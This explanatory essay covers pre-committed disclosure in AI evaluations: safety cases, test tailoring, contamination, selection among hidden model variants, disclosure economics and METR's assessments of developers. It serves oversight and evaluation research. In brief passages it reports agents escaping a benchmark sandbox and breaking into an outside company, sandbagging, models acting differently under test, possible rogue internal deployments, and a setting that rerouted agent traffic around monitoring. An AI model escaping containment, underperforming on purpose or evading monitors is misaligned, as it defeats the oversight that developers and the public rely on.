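# Pre-committed disclosure of evidence in AI evaluations and safety cases

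## What goes wrong when one side sees the other's evidence first

Pre-committed disclosure is a family of procedures for testing AI models in which the developer and the evaluator fix what they will claim, measure and reveal before either sees the other's material. The developer builds the model and makes claims about its safety. The evaluator is a person or organisation outside the development team, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute or the non-profit METR, that tests the model or reviews those claims. Both sides have something to gain from seeing the other's material first. A developer that has seen the tests can fit its claims or its model to them, and an evaluator that has read the developer's argument may struggle to think of a different one.

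An evaluation consists of a defined set of tasks, a way of running a model on them and a rule for scoring the result. A safety case uses such scores as evidence in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and carmakers and health services have since adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: objectives, arguments, evidence, and a scope within which the argument holds. The developer writes the case, so the party with the most at stake in the conclusion also chooses the evidence for it.

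### From a test score to a safety claim

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through this process for cyberattacks. The developer first names a route to harm, for instance that the model lets a technical non-expert find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. It then picks proxy tasks that are safe to run and should track the dangerous skill. These are usually capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in a target computer system. They are easy to score because the solver either finds the string or does not. The developer then sets a threshold, ideally the score that real apprentices reach. If the model stays below it, the developer concludes that the model cannot lift a non-expert to apprentice level.

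In an inability argument like this one, the developer argues that the model could not do the harm even without safeguards. Developers can also argue that safeguards would stop a capable model, or that a capable model would behave well anyway, but inability is the simplest argument and the one they have mostly relied on.

Much depends on the inference from "scored low" to "cannot do it". *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists the conditions for it to hold. The evaluators must have thought of the relevant routes to harm. Success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the real one. Elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools, computing budget and fine-tuning that testers use to draw out what a model can do, must be adequate. Someone has to judge whether each condition is met, and that person may already have seen the other side's materials. Tailoring means fitting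 a claim, a model or a test to those materials after seeing them.

### A claim of 15 per cent and a set of 200 tasks

In a hypothetical case, a developer claims that its model solves fewer than 15% of a certain class of cyber tasks, and an evaluator has 200 such tasks. The claim fails if the model solves 30 or more of them.

| | Developer | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | The training data, earlier versions and their scores, and which prompts and tools get the most out of the model | The 200 tasks, their solutions and the scoring rule |
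| Wants | A score under 15%, in time for the planned release | An accurate score that outsiders will believe, and access to the next model |
| Could alter | The wording of the claim, the model's training, the version it submits, the help it gives with elicitation, what it publishes | The choice of tasks, the attempts and computing budget per task, the scoring rule, the emphasis of the write-up |

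More can go wrong on the developer's side. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers who give outsiders non-public access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. Outsiders also rarely learn how much effort went into getting the model to perform well. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) had coders review documents that report or discuss model scores, and only 13% of the documents gave an elicitation budget.

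But the evaluator can tailor its evidence too. Once it has seen the 15% figure, it could move the score to whichever side of that threshold it prefers by dropping some easy tasks, or by allowing ten attempts at each task instead of the planned one. An evaluator that depends on official relationships with developers is also under pressure to avoid unwelcome results, because it wants to keep its access. Buck, who works at the safety research group Redwood, considers his organisation mostly free of this pressure because it does not depend much on such relationships.

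### Four problems

**Claims worded around known tests.** Suppose the developer has seen the 200 tasks and finds that its model solves 43 of them, or 21.5%, including 28 of the 70 that concern web applications. The developer can now define its class of tasks to exclude web applications and truthfully report that the model solves 15 of 130, which is under 12%. The reader can't tell that the developer chose this definition after seeing the score. Goemans and colleagues list this among the ways their own template could fail, because commercial pressure gives whoever picks the tasks a reason to pick those the system does badly on. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a scheme for reporting evaluations, asks for a public plan that states the intended claims and the grounds for including or excluding tasks before anyone builds the evaluation. The habit of fitting claims to known results leads to what safety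 engineers have long called "paper safety", which Feakins and colleagues describe as a safety case that only rubber-stamps a decision. They do not accuse AI developers of aiming at this, but they think a case written after development to justify release is at risk of it.

**Models adjusted to known tests.** A developer that knows the tests can leave its claim unchanged and adjust the model to fit them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchmaxxing", in which a developer optimises towards a benchmark, say by training on similar examples, without the test items entering the training data, from "benchleaking", in which they do enter it. Benchmaxxing shows up as lower scores when testers slightly change familiar tasks. On 89 coding tasks with altered requirements or starting code, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%, though this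 could partly mean that the altered tasks are harder. The results of a second probe are harder to explain away. On 9 of 63 tasks in another benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what looked like rules from the hidden tests, which its instructions did not contain; its predecessor did so on one task. An automatic judge did the counting, so the exact figures deserve some caution. In one music task the model, when asked for its instructions, listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks, though the task specified none.

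The clearest evidence of leaking comes from base models, which have not yet been trained as chat assistants. When prompted to continue a list of programming problems, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other problems from the same test set with their reference solutions, covering 96.3% of the set. Giving no credit for leaked items across 20 benchmarks lowered its average score from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first to last among the four models compared.

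All of this evidence concerns scores that went up. The developer in the 200-task case wants a lower score. A leak of tasks and solutions into the training data, which can happen by accident, would work against the developer by making the model look more dangerous than it is. To benefit from seeing the tasks, the developer would have to deliberately train the model to refuse or fail them while leaving related skills alone.

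A developer who sees only the scores, and never a test item, can still select favourable results after the fact. Chatbot Arena, a public site that ranks models by users' votes, let some providers test several versions privately and submit only the one they preferred. In simulations for *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points. Trials on the real site showed an advantage even when the underlying models were identical. Meta tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4, and *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) uses that count as its reference point.

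If the model's true rate on tasks of this class is 18%, the developer's claim is false, but a single run on 200 randomly drawn tasks will still come in under 15% about 11% of the time. If p is that chance, the best of k independent runs will come in under 15% with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 70% for ten runs.

Versions of one model are not independent, because they tend to get the same items right and wrong. This reduces the effect of selecting among them, but not by enough to remove the problem. In the scenarios Yang and Chen consider, 27 related variants require the same statistical correction as between 5 and 19 independent ones, and with only five independent tries the 18% model would fall under the line about 45% of the time. An outsider cannot correct for the selection afterwards, because neither the number of hidden variants nor their similarity is public. An outsider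 can only calculate how many hidden tries a published margin would survive, given a stated assumption about how similar the variants are.

Selection also extends to prompts and scoring rules. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a researcher who tries fifteen prompts before settling on one. This is often legitimate, but readers need to know about it, and reruns are so easy that the final paper tends not to mention the search. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the choice of scoring method alone could create an apparent safety result or reverse it.

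An evaluator who reads the developer's argument first may become anchored to it. Suppose the developer's safety case explains that the model fails cyber tasks because it loses track of long sequences of steps. The evaluator will probably check the long sequences, but may not ask whether the developer's own software tools were so poor that any model would have lost track. A report on outside assessment by the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, lists common reasoning flaws that include taking absence of evidence for evidence of absence and using supportive data selectively. Both are harder to notice for a reviewer who has already adopted the developer's way of dividing up the problem. The evidence on anchoring is thinner than for the other problems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues,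 2026) gives the usual advice, that reviewers should reach their own view of the remaining risk before reading the developer's, but bases it on experience rather than experiment.

### What secrecy, a fixed record and a set order each repair

Keeping test tasks secret prevents a developer from training its model against them or wording a claim around them, for as long as they stay secret. But Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five routes and argue that secrecy closes only one, in which the test items themselves enter the training data. Suppose the evaluator built its 200 tasks from published reports of software flaws. The model may have read all of those reports, learned of events that settled a question after the evaluator wrote it, or trained on so many similar tasks that it can infer the answer from the pattern. It may also find the answers during the test. In July 2026, models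 taking a cyber benchmark escaped their sandbox and broke into an outside company's systems, and accounts still differ on whether that breach got them an answer key. Secrecy also does not prevent selection, because a developer that may submit ten versions to a hidden test and see all ten scores can choose the best version without reading any of the tasks.

The remedy for selection is a fixed, dated record of which version will be tested, how many attempts it gets, how the evaluator will score them, and what result would refute the claim. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* sets a goal of this kind, to define in advance which evaluation results would count as above a danger threshold. The record should also include the history of earlier trials, because its commitments don't cover runs that took place before it was written. It has no effect on anchoring,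 because dating an argument doesn't make it less persuasive to the reader.

The remaining option is to agree on the order of exchange. If the developer has to state its claim before it learns anything about the tasks, it cannot word the claim to exclude the web applications. The developer's argument also cannot influence the evaluator's test plan or list of doubts if the evaluator has to write them down before opening the safety case. The two sides need to record the exchange, because otherwise nobody can show afterwards who knew what and when.

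### Producing facts and reviewing evidence

Some evaluators do not have 200 secret tasks. Buck separates assessors who generate facts from assessors who analyse evidence, and complains that widely cited papers on AI auditing conflate them. METR and the AI Security Institute generate facts when they test for dangerous capabilities, while METR analysed evidence that others had produced when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk. Buck doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills differ and he expects third parties to produce only a small share of the facts that a full risk analysis needs.

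An evaluator that produces a score holds test tasks, and its main risk is that they leak to the developer. A reviewer works from the developer's own documents, so it has no test to leak, but it depends on what the developer chose to include and is more exposed to anchoring. Replication falls somewhere in between. Frontier Model Forum describes it as re-running a developer's key evaluations, with the original prompts and scoring methods, to see whether the results repeat. This can catch mistakes but not tailoring, because a test that the developer tuned its model to will produce the same inflated result again. An organization that both scores and reviews has good reason to run its own tests before it reads the developer's safety case.

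### Which score is the good one

In the 200-task case, a low score favours the developer, but on tests of safe behaviour, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, a high score does. Training on leaked test items therefore tends to hurt a claim of inability, because it makes the model look more capable, but it helps a claim of safety, because a model trained on the requests in a refusal test will look safer than it is. On a capability test, the worry is sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance brought about by the developer or the model, while on a behaviour test, the worry is that the model recognises the test and acts better than it otherwise would.

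Weak testing makes a developer's model look safer on both capability and refusal tests, because half-hearted prompting lowers the capability score and half-hearted attacks raise the refusal score. Even a perfect refusal score can miss rare harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses the figure of 520 test prompts. A model that does harm on one prompt in a hundred would pass all 520 only about once in 190 attempts, so a perfect score is strong evidence against that rate. But a model that does harm on one prompt in a thousand would pass all 520 about 59% of the time.

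### The procedure in order

Applied to the 200 tasks, a full procedure has seven steps.

1. **Disclosure terms.** The two sides agree what each will show the other and when, and what they will publish whatever the score turns out to be.
2. **Preregistration.** The developer records its claim of 15%, the definition of the task class, the exact model version and the trials it has already run. The evaluator records its scoring rule, attempts per task, elicitation budget and analysis.
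3. **Sealing.** Each side publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the content of its document without revealing it.
4. **Exchange.** They open the documents, at the same moment or in the order they agreed. The tasks themselves stay with the evaluator.
5. **Testing.** The evaluator runs the model on the 200 tasks, out of the developer's sight.
6. **Re-running.** Another party repeats some or all of the evaluation with the same code, settings and model.
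7. **Checks for gaming.** The evaluator looks for signs that the developer or the model held the score down, for example by trying a parallel form, a second set of tasks written to measure the same skill at the same difficulty.

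## Agreeing in advance what will be disclosed

Suppose the evaluator runs its 200 tasks before agreeing with the developer on publication, and the model solves 43 of them. The developer now has a reason to object to the report. It can call the tasks unrepresentative, ask for another round with different settings, or ask the evaluator to wait until after the release. Some of these objections might be sound, but outsiders can't tell which, because the developer knew the score when it raised them. If the model had solved 20 tasks, the same developer might have pressed for quick publication.

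Before the test, the developer and the evaluator have to negotiate disclosure terms without knowing the result. A developer that wants a veto over disclosure has to defend it on general grounds, such as protecting trade secrets, and the evaluator can infer something about the score the developer expects from its insistence. The developer usually has some idea of the result because it has run similar tests itself, which is one reason to make it record those trials when it preregisters its claim.

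Some evaluators publish standing terms so they don't have to negotiate each test. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, follows the same published principles in every assessment, so a developer that wants an exception has to ask for one. SecureBio based these principles on AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

### When everyone knows the evidence exists

The case for fixing disclosure in advance draws on economic research into why a seller would ever reveal that its product is poor. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom modeled sellers who can stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check whatever a seller discloses. They showed that buyers under these conditions will take silence as a sign that the product is poor.

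To apply this to AI, let x be the risk that a developer's evidence shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, and suppose the public at first considers every value equally likely. The developer knows x and wants the public's estimate of it to be as low as possible. If every developer stayed silent, the public would estimate 0.5, so any developer with x below 0.5 would do better by disclosing. The developers still silent would then all have x between 0.5 and 1, and the public's estimate for them would rise to 0.75. Those with x below 0.75 would then gain by disclosing, which would raise the estimate for the rest to 0.875. This continues until the public takes silence to mean that x is 1.

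Economists call this process unravelling. If it worked reliably for AI, developers would publish everything to avoid looking like the worst of them, and evaluators would hardly need disclosure terms.

### When the evidence may not exist

Ronald Dye explained in 1985 that firms can withhold bad news because investors often do not know whether managers have any news. Similarly, when a developer publishes nothing about cyber risk, outsiders cannot tell whether it is hiding a bad score or never ran the test.

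Let p be the probability that the evidence exists. A developer without evidence stays silent, since it has no way to prove that it has none. A developer with evidence discloses it only if x is below some threshold t. The silent developers therefore fall into two groups. A share 1 − p of all developers have no evidence, and their average risk is 1/2. A share p(1 − t) are hiding evidence, and their average risk is (1 + t)/2. The public cannot tell these groups apart, so its estimate for a silent developer is the weighted average of the two:

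(1 − pt²) / (2(1 − pt))

A developer whose risk is exactly t gains nothing either way, so this estimate must equal t. That gives pt² − 2t + 1 = 0, and the solution between 0 and 1 is

t = (1 − √(1 − p)) / p

At p = 0.75, t is 2/3. Developers whose evidence shows a risk above 2/3 keep quiet, so the public never sees a third of the evidence. Half of all developers are silent, and they divide equally into those with no evidence (average risk 1/2) and those hiding it (average risk 5/6). The public's estimate of 2/3 penalises silence, but it is too high for the developers that never had evidence and too low for the ones hiding it.

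At p = 1, t is also 1 and developers withhold nothing, as Grossman and Milgrom found. But a little doubt is enough for developers to withhold some evidence. At p = 0.99, t is about 0.91, so they withhold roughly the worst 9% of the existing evidence.

A public promise to run and report a test removes doubt about whether the test was run. If a developer has announced that an evaluator will run 200 cyber tasks in March and report the score in April, silence in May can't mean that there was no test. Even if no court would enforce the promise, it puts some pressure on the developer, because readers can treat a missing report as a bad one. The promise has to identify the test, because a developer that has only promised "to evaluate cyber risks" can report a different test with a better result.

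Several assumptions carry this argument:

- The developer can hide evidence but cannot falsify it. Tailoring gets around this, because a developer that has fitted its model to the tests can disclose a real score that misleads.
- Each developer has one piece of evidence. Real developers run many tests and can publish the flattering ones.
- The public knows p and draws the right inference from silence.
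- Chance decides whether the evidence exists. In practice the developer decides, and a duty to disclose bad results gives it a reason not to look for them. A promise to run a test removes that option, though only for the test it names.
- Disclosure costs nothing.

The assumption about cost matters in AI because a test report can reveal trade secrets. Suppose disclosure costs the developer an amount c, on the same scale as x. Even if everyone knows that the evidence exists, the developer discloses it only when x is below 1 − 2c, so at a cost of 0.1 the riskiest fifth of developers stay silent. Terms that lower the cost, such as letting developers remove trade secrets from a report, can therefore lead them to disclose evidence that they would withhold under a stricter agreement. However, developers could also use such terms to remove information that isn't a trade secret.

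### What the agreement has to settle

The basic term of the agreement is that the evaluator will publish the result whatever it is. In the 200-task case, it would publish the number of tasks solved, whether that was 12 or 43. The two sides also have to agree how much else to publish. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, distinguish four levels: nothing, a statement that the assessment took place, a summary of the findings, and a detailed report with the supporting evidence. They worry that a bare statement would falsely reassure readers who took participation as a sign of good practice. Readers who reasoned as Dye's public does would instead be suspicious of an assessment whose findings were not published. Which reaction is more likely depends on whether readers were expecting findings, so the opening announcement should state what the evaluator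 will publish as well as what it will test.

A promise to publish a report is largely void if the developer must approve the report first, because the developer can refuse when the score is bad. Still, a review before publication need not do damage. Sato, a member of METR's staff, listed what was removed from METR's 2025 report on GPT-5: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that such a review was reasonable for a report not meant as formal oversight. That may well be right, but readers have only METR's account to rely on.

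A right to redact gives a developer less control than a right of approval, and how much less depends on the permitted grounds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed letting developers redact material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But findings are often commercially sensitive because they are unfavourable. Someone other than the developer needs to be able to read the removed text and judge the grounds for removing it, as METR (2025) did when it found Anthropic's redactions to a risk report justified on balance.

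The agreement can also protect part of the report from redaction. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms, so readers could at least learn what kind of access the investigators had.

Developers have good reason to see a draft because they know their systems and can catch mistakes. Charnock and colleagues suggest a limited period in which the developer can point out factual errors. The evaluator would keep control of the text and publish any remaining disagreement. But even honest corrections can bias a result. In the 200-task case, the developer will look hardest at the 43 tasks its model solved, and if it finds three that the evaluator scored wrongly, the score drops to 40. Nobody has looked as closely at the 157 failures,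 where correcting scoring errors would raise the score. An evaluator that accepts a correction should apply the same check to every task.

The disclosure argument applies most directly to withdrawal. If a developer may leave without anyone announcing that it took part, the public can't tell whether evidence exists, or distinguish the developer from companies that never volunteered. Charnock and colleagues describe an alternative exit clause that lets the developer block the findings but still tells the public the purpose and dates of the assessment. They point out that this still keeps adverse findings from the public. But it discourages developers from leaving, since everyone knows there was something to report.

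Deadlines prevent either side from using delay as a veto. A report on the 200 tasks published a month after the release cannot influence the decision to release. But a rigid end date can cut an investigation short. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI agreed to two further visits so that the investigators could resolve questions left by earlier drafts, and the time on site grew from the planned two days to six. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance what would count as a complete assessment, and setting a maximum duration so that the commitment is not open-ended.

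Publication may also be too slow, or too dangerous, when an evaluator finds a serious weakness. In March 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal AI agents. He found that changing a single setting relabelled an agent's traffic and routed it around the monitoring. Anthropic fixed another flaw, which had left some agent activity unmonitored, within a day of learning of it. But METR's public report describes no formal procedure that would have applied if Anthropic had declined to fix the problems. An escalation clause names the person who must receive such a finding, and the body that must be told next if that person does nothing.

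### METR's pilot with four developers

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an attempt to apply terms of this kind to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR assessed whole companies instead of single models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, regardless of product releases.

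Each developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Each also answered METR's detailed questionnaire about the models' capabilities and how the company used and monitored AI internally. METR then prepared a private report for each developer, the developer approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report on that basis. One week before publication, METR sent the four companies a draft as a courtesy and made minor edits in response, for accuracy or to add information.

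The developers therefore had a right of approval over their own non-public facts, but not over the report or its main conclusion. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not the means to make them highly robust. METR considers this arrangement a meaningful improvement on earlier ones, which required it to submit certain evaluation reports for approval.

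METR also explains why the pilot falls short of robust accountability. Any developer could leave the pilot silently, for any reason, at any point before it had approved non-public information for the report. A reader who sees four names can't tell whether a fifth company started and left. The developers could also redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. In the redaction summary statement that opens the report, METR declares that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted in the text. METR alone decided what counted as important, and it acknowledges that some interesting supporting details were redacted without a note.

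The companies' influence went beyond the written terms. METR reports that its need for good working relationships with developers affected the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and many smaller decisions. It set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR takes no compensation for its assessments, so payment does not explain this caution, but it does depend on developers for access and free use of their models.

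I would be too quick to call these terms weak on that account alone.

The pilot made it easier for companies to take part, and METR obtained non-public information about four of them. The report deliberately does not separate the companies' results, so a bad result at one reflects on all four. Buck notes that comparability puts pressure on developers to behave better but also gives them more to lose by sharing information. The pilot's terms favoured sharing, so readers learned about the overall level of risk but could not hold any one company to account.

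### The assessment of Anthropic, August to October 2026

METR's next exercise covered a single company, so anonymity was impossible. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and published its report on 5 November. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

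The access was deeper than in the pilot. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes METR's list of what it could access, which includes scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, internal surveys and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews had a wide scope, agreed beforehand, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic declined to provide relevant information that it considered too sensitive.

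Anthropic, like the developers in the pilot, could redact any non-public information, and METR could again tell readers whether its findings depended on the missing material. But Anthropic removed more than the developers in the pilot had. From METR's report of about 100 pages, it cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the detailed description of the data METR had seen. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of METR's summary, mentions a table in which METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

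The redaction statement in the pilot reassured readers that nothing important was missing, but in November METR used it to warn them that a great deal was missing. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. When an assessor uses private facts to reach a conclusion and publishes the conclusion without the facts, Buck calls it "evidence-laundering", though he doesn't mean this as a criticism.

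Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, worsening the risks METR had studied. This is a good argument for withholding research methods, but less clearly one for withholding numbers. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the redactions also limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates of the acceleration. If the agreement had listed the permitted grounds for redaction, METR could have stated which ground Anthropic gave for each one and whether METR agreed. Another option is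 to disclose the full report to a second audience. Although thezvi would have liked fewer redactions, he prefers a redacted report to none, and suggests that Congress subpoena the full version.

### Embedded assessments and legal duties

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work in the developer's offices with access much like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI then made a similar commitment. McCandlish describes METR's autumn assessment as separate from this plan.

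Charnock and colleagues propose stricter terms for such arrangements than those of either METR exercise. Evaluators would be present continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. Developers could redact only on narrow grounds, and evaluators would state whether any redaction was material to their conclusions. Developers would grant requests for relevant information by default and explain each refusal to the evaluators. They would also publish which recommendations they intend to adopt, with a timetable, and their reasons for rejecting the others. Serious findings would go first to a senior employee responsible for safety and then, if unresolved, to the board or another oversight body. If the company's own governance failed, the findings would then go to a government body.

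The fixed schedule keeps the findings current and lets the public notice when a quarterly report does not appear. When assessments are only occasional, Charnock and colleagues warn, developers may be more willing to commission them if they expect good results. The contract would also protect evaluators from legal action for good-faith testing within the agreed scope, since an evaluator that fears a lawsuit may test less or soften its report.

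The main objection is that developers can refuse to take part. Charnock and colleagues concede that detailed reports and outside escalation may make companies less willing while participation is voluntary. They mention the exit clause as a way to lower that barrier, but an agreement cannot contain both that clause and the guarantees they also want that developers cannot block publication of the findings.

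Law can take part of this choice away from the developer. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to ensure that qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. It also requires them to retain a third party every year to audit their compliance with that section of the law.

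These duties differ in what evidence outsiders can expect to exist. Under the European provision, an outside test of the model should exist. The Illinois audit covers compliance, and a developer could comply fully with its published framework while its model solved 43 of the 200 tasks. Neither requirement alone specifies who may redact an unfavourable score, so developers and evaluators still have to agree on the terms of publication.

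### How to score a developer that discloses too little

Assessors who publish ratings of AI companies face the same problem. When a developer does not give enough access, the assessor can give it a bad score or make its best guess. Buck points out that if assessors guess, any developer that is doing surprisingly badly is better off keeping quiet. But if they assume the worst, readers can't take the ratings at face value, and developers can discredit the assessor, especially among employees and others with private information. AI Lab Watch, which rates AI companies on safety, initially rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible or usable.

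Dye's model shows the downside of each rule. Suppose p is again 0.75 and the assessor announces in advance what score a silent developer will get. A developer with evidence then discloses it whenever its true risk is below that score.

| Score for a silent developer | Share of existing evidence withheld | True average risk of silent developers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, the average before any evidence | One half | 0.65 |
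| 0.67, the best estimate given silence | One third | 0.67 |
| 1, the worst case | None | 0.5 |

A score of 0.5 is a poor guess as well as a poor incentive, because it doesn't account for what can be inferred from a developer's silence. The best estimate is accurate on average but leaves a third of the evidence hidden. The worst-case score leads developers to disclose all of their evidence, so the only ones that remain silent are those with nothing to disclose. The score is badly wrong about these developers, and their staff would have good grounds to complain about it.

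Buck thinks that it may be hard to win support for assessments that assume the worst, but that assessors should plausibly try. An assessor could also publish two figures, a best estimate of the risk and a separate score for disclosure. This keeps the estimate honest, but it only creates an incentive to disclose if customers or regulators pay attention to the disclosure score.

The choice matters less as it becomes more certain that evidence exists. If developers have publicly promised to run a test and p rises to 0.99, the best estimate for a silent developer is 0.91, and the assessor loses little accuracy by scoring that developer at 1.

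## Writing down claims, thresholds and analyses before testing

An evaluator who has agreed to publish the score can still choose how to calculate it. Suppose the target computer never starts in ten of the 200 tasks, and the model solves 29 of the other 190. If the evaluator counts the ten broken tasks as failures, the score is 14.5% and the developer's claim holds. If the evaluator drops them, the score is 15.3% and the claim fails. Either rule is defensible, but an evaluator who chooses between them after the test already knows whether the claim will hold under each one.

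Preregistration takes this choice away, but only if the record is specific enough that a stranger could apply it and get the same verdict.

### What the document has to pin down

The claim has to specify which tasks it covers. "Fewer than 15%" could refer to the 200 tasks the evaluator happens to hold, or to every task of that kind. The score is enough to settle the narrower claim. The wider claim also depends on chance, because a model with a true rate of exactly 15% would solve 29 or fewer of 200 randomly drawn tasks about 47% of the time. To support the wider claim with the conventional 5% risk of error, the threshold must be no more than 21 solved tasks, which a 15% model would meet only about 4% of the time. However, a model with a true rate of 10% would exceed that threshold about 35% of the time, so an honest developer could fail to support a true claim. Using more tasks would reduce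 that problem.

The record also needs a stopping rule. A model that solves 20% of tasks in the long run will score under 15% on its first 20 tasks about 21% of the time, but on its first 200 tasks only about 3% of the time. A tester who may stop whenever the score looks good can therefore pass a model that would have failed the full test.

Rules for invalid attempts need the same care. A model may refuse a task, which is poor evidence that it couldn't do it. It may also find the answer somewhere it shouldn't have looked. On a capability test, counting such an attempt as a failure lowers the score and so favours the developer, even though finding the answer that way may have taken some of the skill the test is meant to measure.

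Finally, the two sides should write down what follows from each result. Otherwise, the developer can argue after a bad score that the threshold was never meant to affect the release.

A short preregistration for the 200-task case might read as follows. All the details are invented.

| Item | Entry | Author |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model solves fewer than 15% of tasks that require finding and exploiting a flaw in one networked computer | Developer |
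| Model | The version of 2 March, identified by a fingerprint of its weights file, without refusal training | Developer |
| Earlier trials | Four runs on the developer's own tasks, scoring 11%, 12%, 14% and 17% | Developer |
| Task sample | All 200 tasks, with 20 more in reserve in a fixed order; nobody may drop a category | Evaluator |
| Elicitation and computing budget | The evaluator's agent software and the developer's best prompt; at most 3 million tokens (units of text) and four hours per task | Both |
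| Number of runs | One run, with one attempt per task | Evaluator |
| Invalid or cheating attempts | The next reserve task replaces a broken one. If the model obtains the answer without exploiting the flaw, the evaluator closes the loophole and repeats the task once; a second such attempt counts as solved. Refusals count as unsolved, but more than five void the test | Evaluator |
| Threshold | The claim fails at 30 or more solved tasks | Both |
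| Statistical test | A one-sided exact binomial test at 5%, which 21 or fewer solved tasks pass | Evaluator |
| Stopping rule | The evaluator runs all 200 tasks and shows nobody a score before the last one. It stops early only if the model escapes the test environment, and then reports no score and explains why | Evaluator |
| What follows | At 30 or more, the developer withdraws the claim and cannot use it to justify release. From 22 to 29, it may report the count but claim no rate for the whole class. At 21 or fewer, it may use the claim in its safety case. The evaluator publishes the count in every case | Both |

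The statistical test assumes that the 200 tasks are a fair sample of the class. If the evaluator wrote tasks mainly about flaws it knew well, even a score of 10 wouldn't establish the wider claim.

### Why earlier tries belong in the record

Suppose the model's true rate is 20%, so the developer's claim is false. If each task is an independent draw with that chance of success, the probability that one run of 200 tasks falls below 15% is the probability of 29 or fewer successes:

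P(X ≤ 29) = Σ C(200, i) × 0.2^i × 0.8^(200 − i), for i from 0 to 29, which is 0.0283

A single run would therefore mislead the public about 3% of the time. If the developer can make 27 independent runs and show only the lowest score, the formula given earlier for the best of several runs puts that chance at

1 − (1 − 0.0283)^27 = 0.539

The false claim now has a better than even chance of appearing true. To bring that chance back to about 3%, the evaluator would have to lower the highest passing count from 29 to 23, which it can only do if it knows there were 27 tries.

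The result depends on the runs being independent. A model that reliably solves the same 40 tasks and fails the other 160 will score 40 every time, so repeating the test doesn't help the developer. Yang and Chen treat 27 related variants as equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones, which would put the chance of a false pass between 13% and 42%.

The number 27 comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which counted Meta's private variants. Meta wanted a high score and the developer here wants a low one, but selection works the same way in both cases. The researchers never saw the variants' scores, so the count measures how much opportunity Meta had to select, not how much it gained.

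They did test the mechanism on models from Cohere, where most of them worked. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling the site, and the copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error overlap, so chance could have produced the gap, and a provider that could keep only the better score would have moved past those four models. Two different candidate versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The size of the effect across many variants is less certain. The summary of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives the simulated gain quoted earlier, about 100 points for ten variants, but the main text gives only about 50 points for 20 variants. Cohere also competes on the site, so its researchers have an interest in the result.

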